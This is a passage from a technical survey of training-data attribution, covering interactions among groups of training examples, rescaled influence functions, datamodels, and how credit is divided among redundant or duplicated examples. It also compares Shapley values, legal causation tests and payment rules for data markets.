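$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in G} \nabla m_q^\top u_i \;+\; \frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i \in G}\sum_{j \in G} \kappa_{ij}, \qquad \kappa_{ij} = u_i^\top H_m u_j.$$

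The terms with $i = j$ correct the single effects, and each pair of different examples adds $\kappa_{ij}/n^2$. If the measurement is a loss that curves upwards, $\kappa_{ij}$ is positive when the two removals shift the parameters in similar directions, which makes the pair redundant. It is negative when the shifts oppose each other, which makes the pair complementary. (Along directions where the loss curves downwards, these signs reverse.)

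For logistic regression with two classes, the pairwise term is

$$\kappa_{ij} = (p_i - y_i)(p_j - y_j)\; x_i^\top M x_j, \qquad M = H^{-1} H_m H^{-1},$$

where $x_i$ is the input, $y_i$ is the label (0 or 1) and $p_i$ is the predicted probability of label 1. The two errors in brackets have the same sign if the labels agree and opposite signs if they differ. Two similar photographs of cats are therefore redundant, while a cat and a dog that look alike are complementary because together they show the classifier where the boundary lies.

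One of the two corrections can be zero when the other is not. If the measurement is the mean of ten numbers, it has no curvature, so the formula of Heo and colleagues gives an interaction of zero. But the actual interaction from removing five numbers that are each 1 above the mean is 0.444. When the measurement is curved, both corrections shrink as $1/n^2$, so neither is negligible in principle. Suppose 100 numbers have a mean of 4, and the measurement is half the squared error on a query with the value 5. If a 3 and a 10 are removed, the curvature of the measurement contributes −0.0006 to the interaction, and the curvature of the parameters' response contributes +0.0005. The actual interaction is about −0.00007, so using only the curvature of the measurement overstates its size more than eightfold.

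### How well the corrections predict retraining

Basu and colleagues tested their correction on logistic regression, using MNIST and a synthetic dataset of 10,000 points. They removed between 1.6% and 60% of the data, either at random or from a single class, and measured the loss on a misclassified test example. The correction made little difference for small random groups. When they removed more than 36% of the MNIST images at random, the correction almost always raised the correlation with retraining by more than 40% over the ordinary influence sum. For groups from a single class, the improvement was at least 15% at every size. But on a small neural network with two hidden layers, neither estimate had a significant correlation with retraining.

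Heo and colleagues used much smaller groups, with 400 members each, or 100 on the small UCI Concrete dataset. For each of their six combinations of dataset and model, they chose 50 training examples at random and grouped each with its nearest neighbours, judged by the model's outputs. Adding the pairwise term improved on the influence sum, as described earlier, while summing TRAK or TracIn scores over the group did only about as well as the influence sum.

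Heo and colleagues also tried both corrections together. Adding the parameter correction from Basu and colleagues either changed little or lowered the correlation substantially. Heo and colleagues argue that a neural network's trained parameters may not vary smoothly with the data weights, whereas the test loss does vary smoothly with the parameters. This is a good practical reason to leave out the parameter correction, but the part of the interaction that is then missing may still be large.

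### Correcting each example's own effect

Influence sums often fall short because the single effects are already too small. Rubinstein and Hopkins compute a separate Newton step for each example and add the results:

$$\sum_{i \in G} (H - H_i)^{-1} g_i.$$

Each term accounts for the curvature lost by removing its own example but ignores the curvature lost by removing the rest of the group. In logistic regression and similar models, this is the leverage correction described earlier, which divides each ordinary influence by $1 - h_i$. The result is called a rescaled influence function.

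The correction matters most when a model has many parameters relative to the amount of data. In ordinary least squares, the leverages add up to the number of parameters. With 10 parameters and 1,000 examples, the average leverage is 0.01, and the plain estimate for a typical example is about 1% too small. With 500 parameters, the average leverage is 0.5, and the plain estimate is only half the true effect. When parameters outnumber examples, the fit needs regularisation to have a single solution. If the regularisation is weak, most leverages can be close to 1, because each example almost alone determines some part of the fit. The plain estimate then misses most of the effect, because it uses the curvature from before the removal.

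Rubinstein and Hopkins found this pattern when they compared both kinds of sum with the full Newton step and with retraining. For a model that separated dogs from fish, with 2,048 features and only 1,800 training images, the plain sums were accurate only under strong regularisation, while the rescaled sums stayed accurate throughout. On film reviews with 512 features, the two kinds of sum agreed when there were far more reviews than features. The plain sums got worse as the training set shrank, and the rescaled sums also made visible errors on the smallest sets of reviews.

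These results help explain why influence sums ranked groups so well for Koh and colleagues in 2019. If all examples have similar leverages, the plain sums underestimate every group's effect by a similar factor, so the order doesn't change. On a task with cats and dogs, the factor varied with how the groups were chosen, and the plain sums ranked the groups incorrectly. Rescaling the sums corrected the order.

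Rescaling doesn't help much with near-copies, though. Suppose two identical examples each have a leverage of 0.4 and a plain influence of 1. The plain sum is 2 and the rescaled sum is 3.3, but the actual effect of removing both is 10.

### Fitting interactions of any size

Heidari and colleagues learn interactions from retrained models instead of gradients. They divide the training data into $d$ groups and let $z_j$ be 1 if group $j$ is present and 0 otherwise. A complete datamodel would need one coefficient for every possible set of groups, about 16.8 million for 24 groups. The usual way to reduce this number is to allow only pairs or triples. A tensor network datamodel allows interactions of any size but limits how many separate patterns they can follow. One version is a sum of $R$ products:

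$$g(z) = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \prod_{j=1}^{d} (\alpha_{rj} + \beta_{rj} z_j).$$

With 24 groups and four products, we have to fit 192 numbers. If a model can answer a question only when groups 1 to 4 are all present, the single product $z_1 z_2 z_3 z_4$ describes this exactly. A datamodel with only pairs can't represent this four-way interaction. If either of two groups is enough, the formula $1 - (1-z_1)(1-z_2)$ takes two products. Heidari and colleagues prove that when each question needs a particular set of groups, $R$ never has to exceed the number of different sets, however large the sets are.

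Another version, the tensor train, puts the groups in a line and passes a short list of numbers along it. Each group has two matrices, one that multiplies the list if the group is present and one that multiplies it if the group is absent. A poor ordering of the groups can require much longer lists.

On the task in which small transformers combine arithmetic steps, both versions did better after 512 training subsets than every competing datamodel after 1,024. The competitors included datamodels with pairs and triples, and a kernel regression, which predicts from similar subsets. The 1,024 subsets are only 0.006% of those possible, but each required training a transformer.

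More flexible models weren't always more accurate. One competing model, which included a small number of selected interactions among up to three groups, had less than half the linear datamodel's error on unseen random subsets. But when the researchers removed every group that taught one of the required steps, its typical error was 6.29, more than twice the linear datamodel's 2.74.

The advantage of tensor networks also depends on the task. In one test, Heidari and colleagues trained classifiers on a language model's internal representations, with the data divided into ten groups. Kernel regression estimated pairwise interactions about three times as accurately as the tensor train.

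### Interactions that change sign during training

With few enough groups, researchers can train on every subset instead of fitting a datamodel. Heidari and colleagues did this for a modular-arithmetic task in which the model writes out its intermediate steps. The training expressions had two, three, four or five operators. They randomly split each of these four types in half, which gave eight groups and 256 subsets, and trained on every subset with three seeds. They measured accuracy on new expressions every two epochs.

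The non-additivity index, $1 - R^2$, measures how far the groups' effects are from adding up. It is the share of the variance across all subsets that the best linear datamodel leaves unexplained. In the earlier example of a model that needs two of three similar images, the index is 0.25. In the arithmetic experiment, after averaging over the three seeds, it reached about 0.66 during training and was about 0.22 at the end. Training noise doesn't add up over groups either, so it probably raised these two values somewhat.

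For two groups $i$ and $j$, they averaged the following difference over all subsets $S$ of the other six:

$$v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S),$$

where $v$ is the accuracy after training on a subset. Because accuracy is better when it is higher, a negative value here means that the groups are redundant. The two halves of the five-operator data were complementary around the time when the model learned to solve five-operator expressions. By the end of training they were redundant, with an average interaction of −0.20. A likely explanation is that half the data was too little to learn from quickly but enough once training had gone on for longer.

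An interaction measured at one checkpoint may therefore not hold at another. A developer might need both halves for a short run but could drop either half for a long run with little loss. Heo and colleagues compute their pairwise term from the gradients and curvature at a single checkpoint, so it can't predict this kind of reversal.

### Finding the most influential group

All these methods can score a chosen group. Finding the most influential group is harder, because there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 examples from 1,000.

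If effects added up, the best group of size $k$ would simply be the $k$ examples with the highest scores. Hu and colleagues describe ZAMinfluence, a well-known algorithm that uses influence scores to select data points this way. Economists have used it to check whether a study's conclusion depends on a handful of observations. But when examples interact, the top scorers can make a poor group, as they did in regression and in selecting instructions for Llama-3.1-8B.

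A greedy search takes interactions into account by choosing one example, rescoring the rest, and repeating. It can still fail because it never reverses a choice. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) gives an example with a line fitted through five points. Removing point A changes the slope more than removing any other single point, so the greedy search removes it first. But the most influential group of three is the three leftmost points, because removing them together flattens the line completely. That group doesn't include A, so the search can't find it after the first step.

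Such failures may be uncommon in ordinary regression data. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) found that greedy searches failed in artificial examples, but found no realistic examples of failure when the search used exact effects. This result may not hold for web text, where exact copies are common, because a greedy search can overlook a pair of copies, as happened with the information scores of Tailor and colleagues.

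Basu and colleagues choose the examples in a group together, by giving every example an adjustable weight and searching for the weights that maximise their second-order estimate. They limit the total weight instead of the number of examples. On synthetic data, this found groups with a higher estimated influence than the top-scoring examples. However, they calculated that influence with the same formula the search maximised, so the result doesn't show that removing these groups would have a larger effect after retraining.

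Heo and colleagues use a greedy search to add data. If $S$ is the set they have already selected and $u_S$ is the sum of its members' $u_i$, the estimated change in loss from adding example $i$ is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\nabla m_q^\top u_i + \frac{1}{n^2}\, u_S^\top H_m u_i + \frac{1}{2n^2}\, u_i^\top H_m u_i.$$

At each step, the search selects the example with the lowest value. The middle term is the overlap penalty mentioned earlier, and updating it requires no new gradients. In the Llama-3.1-8B experiment, the search took under a minute per task once the gradients were ready. The whole procedure used 31 GPU-hours, compared with 315 for LESS.

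Heo and colleagues' greedy search selected the data that gave the best results on five of the seven tasks. On the school mathematics problems, it scored 53%, compared with about 58% for two methods that chose instructions similar to the task. They don't prove that the search finds a near-optimal set. The gradients also all come from one early checkpoint, so rescoring doesn't account for how the selected data would change the model.

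### Are the estimated interactions larger than the noise?

The interaction between two examples is estimated by combining four averages over seeds. If each average uses $k$ independent runs, the estimate has a standard error of $2\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, where $\sigma$ is the training noise. When $\sigma$ is 20 times the interaction, getting an estimate two standard errors from zero takes 6,400 runs per average, or 25,600 in total. If the interaction is ten times smaller and the noise is the same, the total rises to 2.56 million runs.

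In both second-order formulas, the interaction of a single pair shrinks as $1/n^2$, where $n$ is the dataset size. If the noise stays the same, the number of runs needed to measure it grows as $n^4$, so doubling the dataset requires 16 times as many runs. For two ordinary documents in a large corpus, the interaction is almost certainly too small to measure by retraining.

Groups are much easier because they contain so many pairs. A group of 400 has 79,800, and if its members are similar, most of the pairwise terms have the same sign and add up. Heo and colleagues don't say how many seeds they used for each removed group, so it is hard to tell how much noise remained in their targets. But the improvement in all six settings suggests that their pairwise terms contain information about the group.

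The arithmetic experiment gives clearer evidence for large groups. The interaction between the two halves of the five-operator data was between −0.22 and −0.17 for all three seeds, so its sign at the end of training did not depend on the seed. Each value is also an average over 64 combinations of the other groups, which removes much of the noise from individual runs.

Accurate estimates for groups don't show that the estimate for any particular pair is right, because errors in thousands of pairwise terms can cancel in the total. Heo and colleagues found that their highest average values were for images of the same class and their lowest were for similar-looking images of different classes. This matches their theory, but they calculated the values with the formula rather than by retraining without the pairs. A developer who uses such a formula to list the most redundant pairs in a dataset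 should test some of them by removing many similar pairs at once, because the combined effect is more likely to exceed the noise.

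## Which example gets the credit when several would have sufficed?

Suppose a training set contains five copies of a sentence that states a fact. Training on the sentence lowers a model's error rate on questions about the fact by 0.10, and one copy lowers it as much as five do. Removing any single copy changes nothing, so each copy's leave-one-out effect is 0, but removing all five raises the error rate by 0.10. Dividing the credit equally would give each copy 0.02, although removing one copy never changes the error rate by that amount.

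Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when several things happened and each would have been enough to produce it. Among training examples, this is an extreme form of interaction, and even knowing the exact effects does not settle how to divide the credit.

### Splitting the credit over every order

Bai and Zhi (2026) generalize this example in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*. Their training pool consists of groups of $m$ interchangeable examples. The model can learn everything in a group from any one member, and each group with no members in the training set adds $\rho$ to the error. If $m$ is at least 2, removing one example from the pool still leaves another from its group, so every leave-one-out effect is zero, however much the data matter together.

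They compare this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a team earns. Put all the examples in a random order, add them to the training set one at a time, and record how much each one lowers the error as it joins. An example's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R(S_i^\pi) - R(S_i^\pi \cup \{i\})\big],$$

where $R$ is the error and $S_i^\pi$ is the set of examples that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. In this model, an example lowers the error only if it is the first of its group to join. That happens with probability $1/m$, so its Shapley value is $\rho/m$. With $\rho = 0.10$ and five copies, each gets 0.02. Shapley values always add up to the total improvement.

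Neither score helps much in choosing a small training set from such a pool. If all the groups are the same size, every example has the same score, so taking the top scorers amounts to drawing at random. With ten large groups, ten random picks cover about 6.5 groups on average, while taking each pick from a group not yet covered reaches all ten. Scores computed on real data can do worse than random. Bai and Zhi used a Shapley method for nearest-neighbour classifiers to pick ten CIFAR-10 images. The top scorers covered 5.3 of the ten classes on average and gave 43% accuracy, compared with 6.3 classes and 54% for random picks.

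This depends on the group sizes, as Bai and Zhi point out. Suppose a pool has nine unique examples and one group of 91 copies, and we can keep nine examples. Leave-one-out effects are $\rho$ for each unique example and 0 for each copy, so choosing the highest scores selects the nine unique examples, which cover nine groups. A random draw of nine would cover about 1.8 groups on average. A score of zero is useful to someone who wants to know which examples can't be removed from the training set without loss.

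### Four ways to assign the credit

People give at least four answers to the question of which copy deserves the credit:

| Answer | Credit per copy | Total | What it tells us |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copy matters | 0 | 0 | Whether deleting this copy alone would change the model |
| Each matters fully | 0.10 | 0.50 | What this copy would have done without the others |
| All share equally | 0.02 | 0.10 | How to divide a fixed amount among identical copies |
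| The first one seen takes the credit | 0.10 for one, 0 for the rest | 0.10 | Which copy taught the model in a particular order |

If a rights holder asks a developer to delete her copy, the first row correctly predicts that the model will still retain the fact. The second row is better for checking whether a page could have leaked a benchmark answer by itself, but it is a bad guide to buying data because it counts the same benefit five times. The third row averages the fourth row's first-come rule over all possible orders.

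### What lawyers and philosophers count as a cause

Courts faced this problem long before machine learning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the usual legal test is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act, known as the but-for test. Leave-one-out retraining applies the same test to a training example. If two fires join and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, the but-for test implies that neither fire caused the damage. Courts reject this conclusion and hold each fire-setter liable.

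The NESS test, developed by the legal scholar Richard Wright, avoids this result. It counts a condition as a cause if it is a necessary element of some sufficient set of conditions. The first fire, the dry house and the wind are together sufficient for the damage without the second fire, but the house and the wind alone are not, so the first fire is a cause. By the same reasoning, each of the five copies is a cause.

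Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl reach a similar conclusion using equations that describe how events depend on one another. In *Causes and Explanations*, they consider two arsonists, either of whom could have burned down a forest alone. Halpern (2014) explains in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that an event is an actual cause if the outcome depends on it under some permitted change to the other circumstances. The definition limits which changes are permitted, because otherwise almost anything could be a cause. If we delete any four of the five copies, the answer depends on the remaining one, so each copy is a cause. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) gives a formal version of the NESS test that agrees with this definition on all of Halpern and Pearl's own examples.

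None of this gives each example a share of the credit. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, defines an event's degree of responsibility as $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the smallest number of changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. With five copies, we have to delete four before the fifth matters, so each has a responsibility of 1/5. This equals the Shapley share, but the two measures differ in general. When a candidate wins 11–0, five votes have to switch before any remaining one is decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6, while the Shapley share is 1/11. The responsibilities add up to 11/6, so they can't be used as shares of a payment.

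The redundant and complementary pairs from earlier show how the tests differ. A correct answer is worth 1:

| | Either document is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out loss, per document | 0 | 1 |
| NESS test | Each is a cause | Each is a cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley value is the same in these two cases, even though deleting one document is safe in only one of them. The revised definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) distinguishes them. When either document is enough, each is only part of a cause, and the pair is the cause. Applied to retraining, this definition assigns the 0.10 to the group of five copies as a whole, without dividing it among them.

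Philosophers haven't agreed on a definition of actual causation. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, thinks that testing definitions against intuitions about cases can't produce a consensus by itself. He returns to the idea behind the NESS test and derives twelve more definitions from it. Attribution researchers seem unlikely to find one formula that answers all these questions.

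When several causes would each have been enough, a court can ask whether the house would have burned down exactly when and how it did, rather than whether it would have burned down at all. A researcher can similarly replace right-or-wrong accuracy with the loss, which usually changes slightly when one copy is removed. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that if the outcome is described in fine enough detail, everything seems to cause everything else. Removing an unrelated document would also change the loss by a tiny amount.

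### Did the first copy do the work?

Causation theorists treat the case differently if one fire destroys the house before the other arrives. They then count only the first fire as the cause. They call this preemption, and it is the best argument for crediting the first copy the model was trained on.

Training is rarely so clear-cut. Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards 1 each time the model trains on a copy of the same example. With five copies, the first closes half the original gap, the second a quarter, and the fifth 1/32. The first copy moves the parameter 16 times as far as the last, but the final value doesn't depend on it any more than on the others. Leaving out any one copy leaves four halvings, so the final gap is 1/16 instead of 1/32.

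Halpern discusses a similar case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits it first. If the description includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke, both throws are causes. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, only Suzy's throw is. Similarly, a description of training that lists only the documents in the dataset can't distinguish one of five identical copies from the others. A record of the updates can identify the copy that came first, but the order is usually random and changes with the seed. In a run of several epochs, every copy comes up again, so being first matters less.

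### Lower scores for text that the model remembers better

In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) used retraining to measure how near-duplicates affect attribution scores. Their dataset contained 1,000 unique question-and-answer records and another 100 records that each appeared in five versions, the original and four copies with one randomly replaced token in the answer. They trained GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, 1,000 times, each time on a random half of the records. They calculated each record's self-influence by comparing its average loss in the runs with and without it.

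| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Extraction (BLEU) | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence ÷ second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

BLEU measures how closely the model's answer matches the text of the true one. The records with near-duplicates scored about five times as high on BLEU, even though their self-influence was only about a third as high. We'd expect the model to memorise these records more, because an average run contained 2.5 versions of each. Someone who used self-influence to find the records most at risk of leaking would therefore tend to pick the wrong ones.

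The size of the drop also shows how well the five versions could replace one another. If any one version could fully replace the others, a version would have mattered only in runs without the other four. About one run in 16 meets that condition, so we'd expect a self-influence of about 1.410/16, or 0.09. The measured 0.495 is more than five times that, which suggests that adding more versions kept lowering the loss. Copies of real text probably share credit in this partial way more often than they follow the all-or-nothing example.

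The last row of the table suggests a way to spot the problem. A unique record has by far the most influence on its own loss, whereas for a record with near-duplicates, several others come close. Meeus and colleagues also trained 1,000 image classifiers on samples from 20,000 CIFAR-10 images. Among images with above-median self-influence, they looked for the one with the smallest ratio between the largest and second-largest influences on it. That image had a self-influence of 0.6680, and a near-duplicate had an influence of 0.6681 on it. The next five images they checked also had near-duplicates. However, six hand-inspected cases don't show how many duplicates the ratio would miss, and comparing the images directly would take far less computation.

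### Fifty documents that state the same fact

Web text usually repeats a fact in different words. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, each with 1 to 50 differently worded documents. They then measured recall, the fraction of a fact's $N$ documents that an attribution method ranked in its top $N$. As $N$ rose from 1 to 50 in their task with made-up functions, recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC.

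Shared credit looks like the obvious explanation, but Yu and colleagues blame the way the methods combine scores for individual tokens. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and averaging over the whole document drowns them out. The usual loss makes this worse. If the model gives a token probability $p$, then

$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (1-p)\, \nabla L_{\text{log-odds}},$$

so a token that the model predicts with 99% confidence has a cross-entropy gradient only a hundredth as large as its log-odds gradient. In one test with 50 documents per fact and added distractors, simple gradient dot products had a recall of 0.01. Using only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised it to 0.30, switching to log-odds raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. The gradients clearly still contained the evidence.

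This doesn't rule out a role for shared credit. The factor $1-p$ is small when the model already assigns the answer a high probability, and training on 50 documents that state the same fact is likely to raise that probability. Dropping the factor therefore removes one reason why redundant documents have small scores. Recall also counts all 50 documents as correct answers, which is closer to the NESS test than to the but-for test. A method that perfectly predicted leave-one-out effects could do badly on this measure, because removing one document in 50 may have almost no effect.

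Yu and colleagues also ran a retraining test on a separate set of facts, where they removed the highest-ranked documents together. At the largest number of removals, accuracy fell by 8% with the original TRAK scores and by 40% when TRAK used log-odds. The log-odds scores were much better at finding documents that matter as a group, but the test doesn't show whether any one of them mattered alone.

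### Near-duplicates need a threshold

Grouping exact copies takes no judgment, but someone has to decide when two different texts count as the same. Meeus and colleagues define near-duplicates as texts whose distance is above zero and below a chosen threshold. Suppose the threshold is four words, report A differs from report B by three words, and B differs from C by three others. A and C then differ by six words, so they aren't near-duplicates, even though each is a near-duplicate of B.

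If the three reports together are worth 0.12, C's credit depends on how we group them, even though the model's behaviour stays the same. If we link chains of near-duplicates, all three reports form one group and C gets 0.04. If every pair in a group has to be within the threshold, C could stand alone and get half the credit, 0.06, or share a group with B and get 0.03.

No single threshold for treating examples as interchangeable will suit every query. Two reports that differ only in a date are interchangeable when the query is about where something happened, but not when it is about the date. Retraining on different combinations of the reports would measure directly whether they are interchangeable for a given query, without a threshold, but it takes many runs and the differences may be smaller than the training noise.

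Clustering duplicates before scoring is still a sensible shortcut if the researcher measures the effect of removing a whole cluster. Adding up the members' leave-one-out effects would give zero. Deleting the duplicates before training produces a different model, which may have memorised less, and its scores don't explain the original model.

*SCARV* (2026) tests a milder approach, which pools the scores of similar examples and also combines scores from several seeds. Most of the experiments rank sentences with simple text classifiers, using scores such as the loss. These are the average rank correlations between repeated rankings in a test with artificial redundancy:

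| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Remove near-duplicates, then rank | 0.735 |
| Pool scores within clusters | 0.786 |
| Original scores from one run | 0.788 |
| Pool within clusters and take the median over five seeds | 0.890 |
| Average over five seeds, no clusters | 0.947 |

Averaging over seeds accounted for nearly all the improvement, and clustering alone did not improve stability. On a set of real questions from Quora, clustering slightly raised the correlation for one kind of score, from 0.936 to 0.948. It also helped when only one or two seeds were available. With three or more, the best method without clusters performed best in all 72 comparisons.

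Random clusters also gave stable rankings, probably because pooling any group of scores averages out some noise. A stable ranking is therefore no evidence that the clusters contain real duplicates, and *SCARV* recommends checking them separately.

### Copying one's own data for money

Equal division becomes a problem when people receive money for each item. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) describes two sellers, A and B, who offer identical data and get half the payment each under the Shapley value. A then lists a second copy of her own data. There are now three identical items, so A gets 2/3 and B gets 1/3, although the model is no better than before. With 99 copies, A would get 99% of the money. (The sellers there offer features, meaning columns of a table, but the arithmetic is the same for examples.)

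*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) mentions an earlier heuristic that lowers the Shapley values of similar data. This again requires choosing a similarity measure. A seller can paraphrase copies of her text until they no longer count as similar, and an honest seller may lose money because someone else's data happen to resemble hers.

*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) changes the weights in the average instead. One rule that resists copying is the Banzhaf value, an item's average contribution when each of the other items is present half the time. The coefficients of a linear datamodel fitted to random halves estimate the same quantity. Here is what A and B get under each rule, as fractions of the data's total value:

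| Copies that A sells | Shapley: A | Shapley: B | Banzhaf: A | Banzhaf: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/8 |

Under the Banzhaf value, a second copy leaves A's payment unchanged but still halves B's, and a third lowers both. Part of the money also goes to nobody, since the payments add up to 3/4 of the value with two copies from A and 1/2 with three. The "Robust Shapley value", a down-weighted version from the same paper, can also pay out less than the total.

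This conflict is unavoidable for exact copies. If a rule pays out the full value and pays identical items equally, a seller with more copies gets more of the money. To prevent this, a market has to give up one of these conditions or stop paying per item, for example by treating everything from one seller as a unit. *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (2023) proposes a rule for sellers of features that resists copying, still pays out the whole budget, and better reflects how much the model relies on each feature. Such a rule could treat two identical columns differently, because a fitted model can rely on one and ignore the other. Identical training texts can't be told apart this way in the finished model, so paying only the original author would require other evidence, such as publication dates.

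## Are documents, sources and domains better units of attribution than examples?

If a data market pays per seller, sellers gain nothing by listing the same text twice. Larger units also make effects easier to distinguish from training noise, because removing many examples usually changes a model more than removing one.

### How much easier a group is to measure

In the earlier example, the training noise was 20 times the effect of removing one photograph, and measuring that effect took 3,200 runs per arm. Suppose the researcher removes 20 such photographs together. If their effects add up and all push the measurement the same way, the group effect is as large as the noise, and she needs only

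$$k = 2\left(\frac{2\sigma}{20\,\Delta}\right)^2 = 2 \times 2^2 = 8$$

runs per arm. If each photograph is equally likely to push either way, most of the effects cancel. A typical group effect is then only $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5, times a single one, and she needs 160 runs.

| Effects in a group of 20 | Group effect ÷ single effect | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| All push the same way | 20 | 8 |
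| 14 push one way, 6 the other | 8 | 50 |
| Random directions | about 4.5 | 160 |
| Ten push each way | 0 | No number is enough |

Grouping also leaves fewer effects to measure. Measuring the effect of every CIFAR-10 image separately would take about 86 years on one processor. Measuring 2,500 groups of 20 would take about four days if the images in each group had effects in the same direction, and about eleven weeks if the directions were random.

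The gain therefore depends on finding examples whose effects have the same sign. In *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) formed groups both at random and by clustering examples with similar gradients. Even the most important random groups of 64 were split about evenly between examples with positive and negative scores, while the most important gradient cluster had only positive ones. Making groups larger doesn't remove the noise by itself. Vary and colleagues remove a random half of the training data at a time and still average over 20 to 40 seeds for each half.

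### Copies inside a group and between groups

If five documents state the same fact and a developer removes them together, the group effect measures how much the fact mattered, and the developer doesn't have to split the credit among the documents. But if two of the documents come from one website and three from another, and the developer groups by website, removing either website leaves the fact in the training data, so each website has an effect of zero. Grouping by website removes the overdetermination within each website but not between them.

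Large groups of examples can be redundant. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a language model fine-tuned on 62,562 reasoning examples scored 69.5 on average, and one fine-tuned on a random quarter of them scored 69.0. If four suppliers had each provided a random quarter, removing any one supplier's data would probably have changed the score very little.

Interactions between datasets matter when developers use group effects to choose data. *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025) fine-tunes a search model on 15 datasets, repeats the training with each dataset left out in turn, then trains on only the seven whose removal hurt performance most. Such a rule could discard both datasets in a redundant pair, because removing either one does little harm while the other remains.

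### Adding up scores or scoring the group as one item

A researcher can score a group by adding up its members' scores or by treating it as a single item. The two results differ by the interaction among the members when the scores come from retraining, but influence functions give the same result either way because the gradient of the group's total loss is the sum of its members' gradients.

Ley and colleagues use this fact to save time. Their framework divides the training data into $k$ non-overlapping groups and computes one gradient per group instead of one per example. On a graphics processor, this takes about as long as computing the gradient for a single example if the group fits into one batch. Groups larger than a batch bring little further gain. With retraining, the same framework requires $k+1$ models instead of $n+1$, before any repetition over seeds. The gradient version is faster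 than adding up separate scores, but it also leaves out the interactions.

Grouping also changes TRAK's results. TRAK estimates curvature by multiplying each example's gradient by itself and summing the results, whereas the grouped version sums the gradients in each group before multiplying. Gradients of 1 and −1 then contribute 0 instead of 2. Two gradients of 1 contribute 4 instead of 2, but this does less harm because similar groups of the same size are inflated by roughly the same factor. This is another reason to group examples whose gradients agree.

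Ley and colleagues report speedups of up to 10 to 50 times. To see how much detail this loses, they gave some training examples false labels and checked how quickly each method's ranking led to them. In this table, 0.5 is what random checking would achieve:

| Method and dataset | Single examples | Groups of 64 | Groups of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, CIFAR-10 | 0.700 (558 s) | 0.705 (32 s) | 0.707 (24 s) |
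| TracIn, MNIST | 0.637 (208 s) | 0.642 (8 s) | 0.529 (6 s) |
| Influence functions, QNLI | 0.667 (2,207 s) | 0.605 (145 s) | 0.508 (135 s) |

(QNLI is a task in which a model decides whether a sentence answers a question.)

On CIFAR-10, grouping examples saved time without making the results worse. On the other two datasets, groups of 256 were nearly useless, because a mislabelled example gets the same score as the 255 others in its group.

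Scoring groups worked much better than scoring single examples for pruning, where the researchers removed the data with the lowest scores. After they removed 75% of QNLI using TracIn, accuracy was 83.3% with groups of 1,024 examples and 46.4% with single examples. QNLI has two possible answers, so 46.4% is worse than guessing, and the single-example scores must have selected a badly skewed training set. Large groups may have done better mainly because the data left after pruning was closer to a random sample. A comparison with random pruning would test this.

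Ley and colleagues also argue that attribution to single examples "may be ill-defined", because a stable learning algorithm produces nearly the same model when one example out of billions is missing. This is a good argument that the effect is too small to measure, but the expected effect still has a definite value.

### Labelling rules and crowdworkers

Koh and colleagues gave two early examples of attribution to sources, both with logistic regression. In one, the task was to decide whether a sentence states that a chemical causes a disease. The labels came from 28 labelling functions, simple rules that either label a sentence or abstain. Functions that labelled more sentences had more influence, but more accurate functions did not.

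This is partly because each function could give only one label, positive or negative. Removing a function that labelled many sentences therefore changed the balance between the two classes, which helped the model on one class and hurt it on the other. If added together, these two effects would mostly have cancelled out.

The other example concerned 380 crowdworkers who wrote sentence pairs for a language dataset. The number of pairs a worker wrote didn't predict that worker's influence. Workers whose pairs improved performance on genres such as fiction and face-to-face conversation tended to worsen it on genres such as travel guides and government documents, and vice versa. The most prolific worker wrote 35,000 pairs, spread about evenly over the genres, and also helped on some genres and hurt on others. The paper is inconsistent about that worker's overall effect. Its main text reports that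 retraining without the 35,000 pairs made test performance worse, while its appendix describes the worker as lowering performance on many genres.

These results are a reason not to pay sources by volume, though the classifier in the crowdworker study was only 50.4% accurate on a task with three possible answers. The results also show that the choice of measurement matters as much for a source as for a single example.

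### Removing groups from language-model training data

In their work on LoRIF, Li and colleagues removed much larger groups from the training data of GPT2-small. The data were 232,585 blocks of Wikipedia text. For each of ten queries, they removed the blocks with the highest or lowest scores and retrained with three seeds. The table shows the average change in the query's perplexity, which is higher when the model finds the text less predictable:

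| Blocks removed | Highest scores removed | Lowest scores removed |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | −0.07 |
| 2,325 (1%) | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 23,258 (10%) | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 58,146 (25%) | +13.11 | −4.25 |

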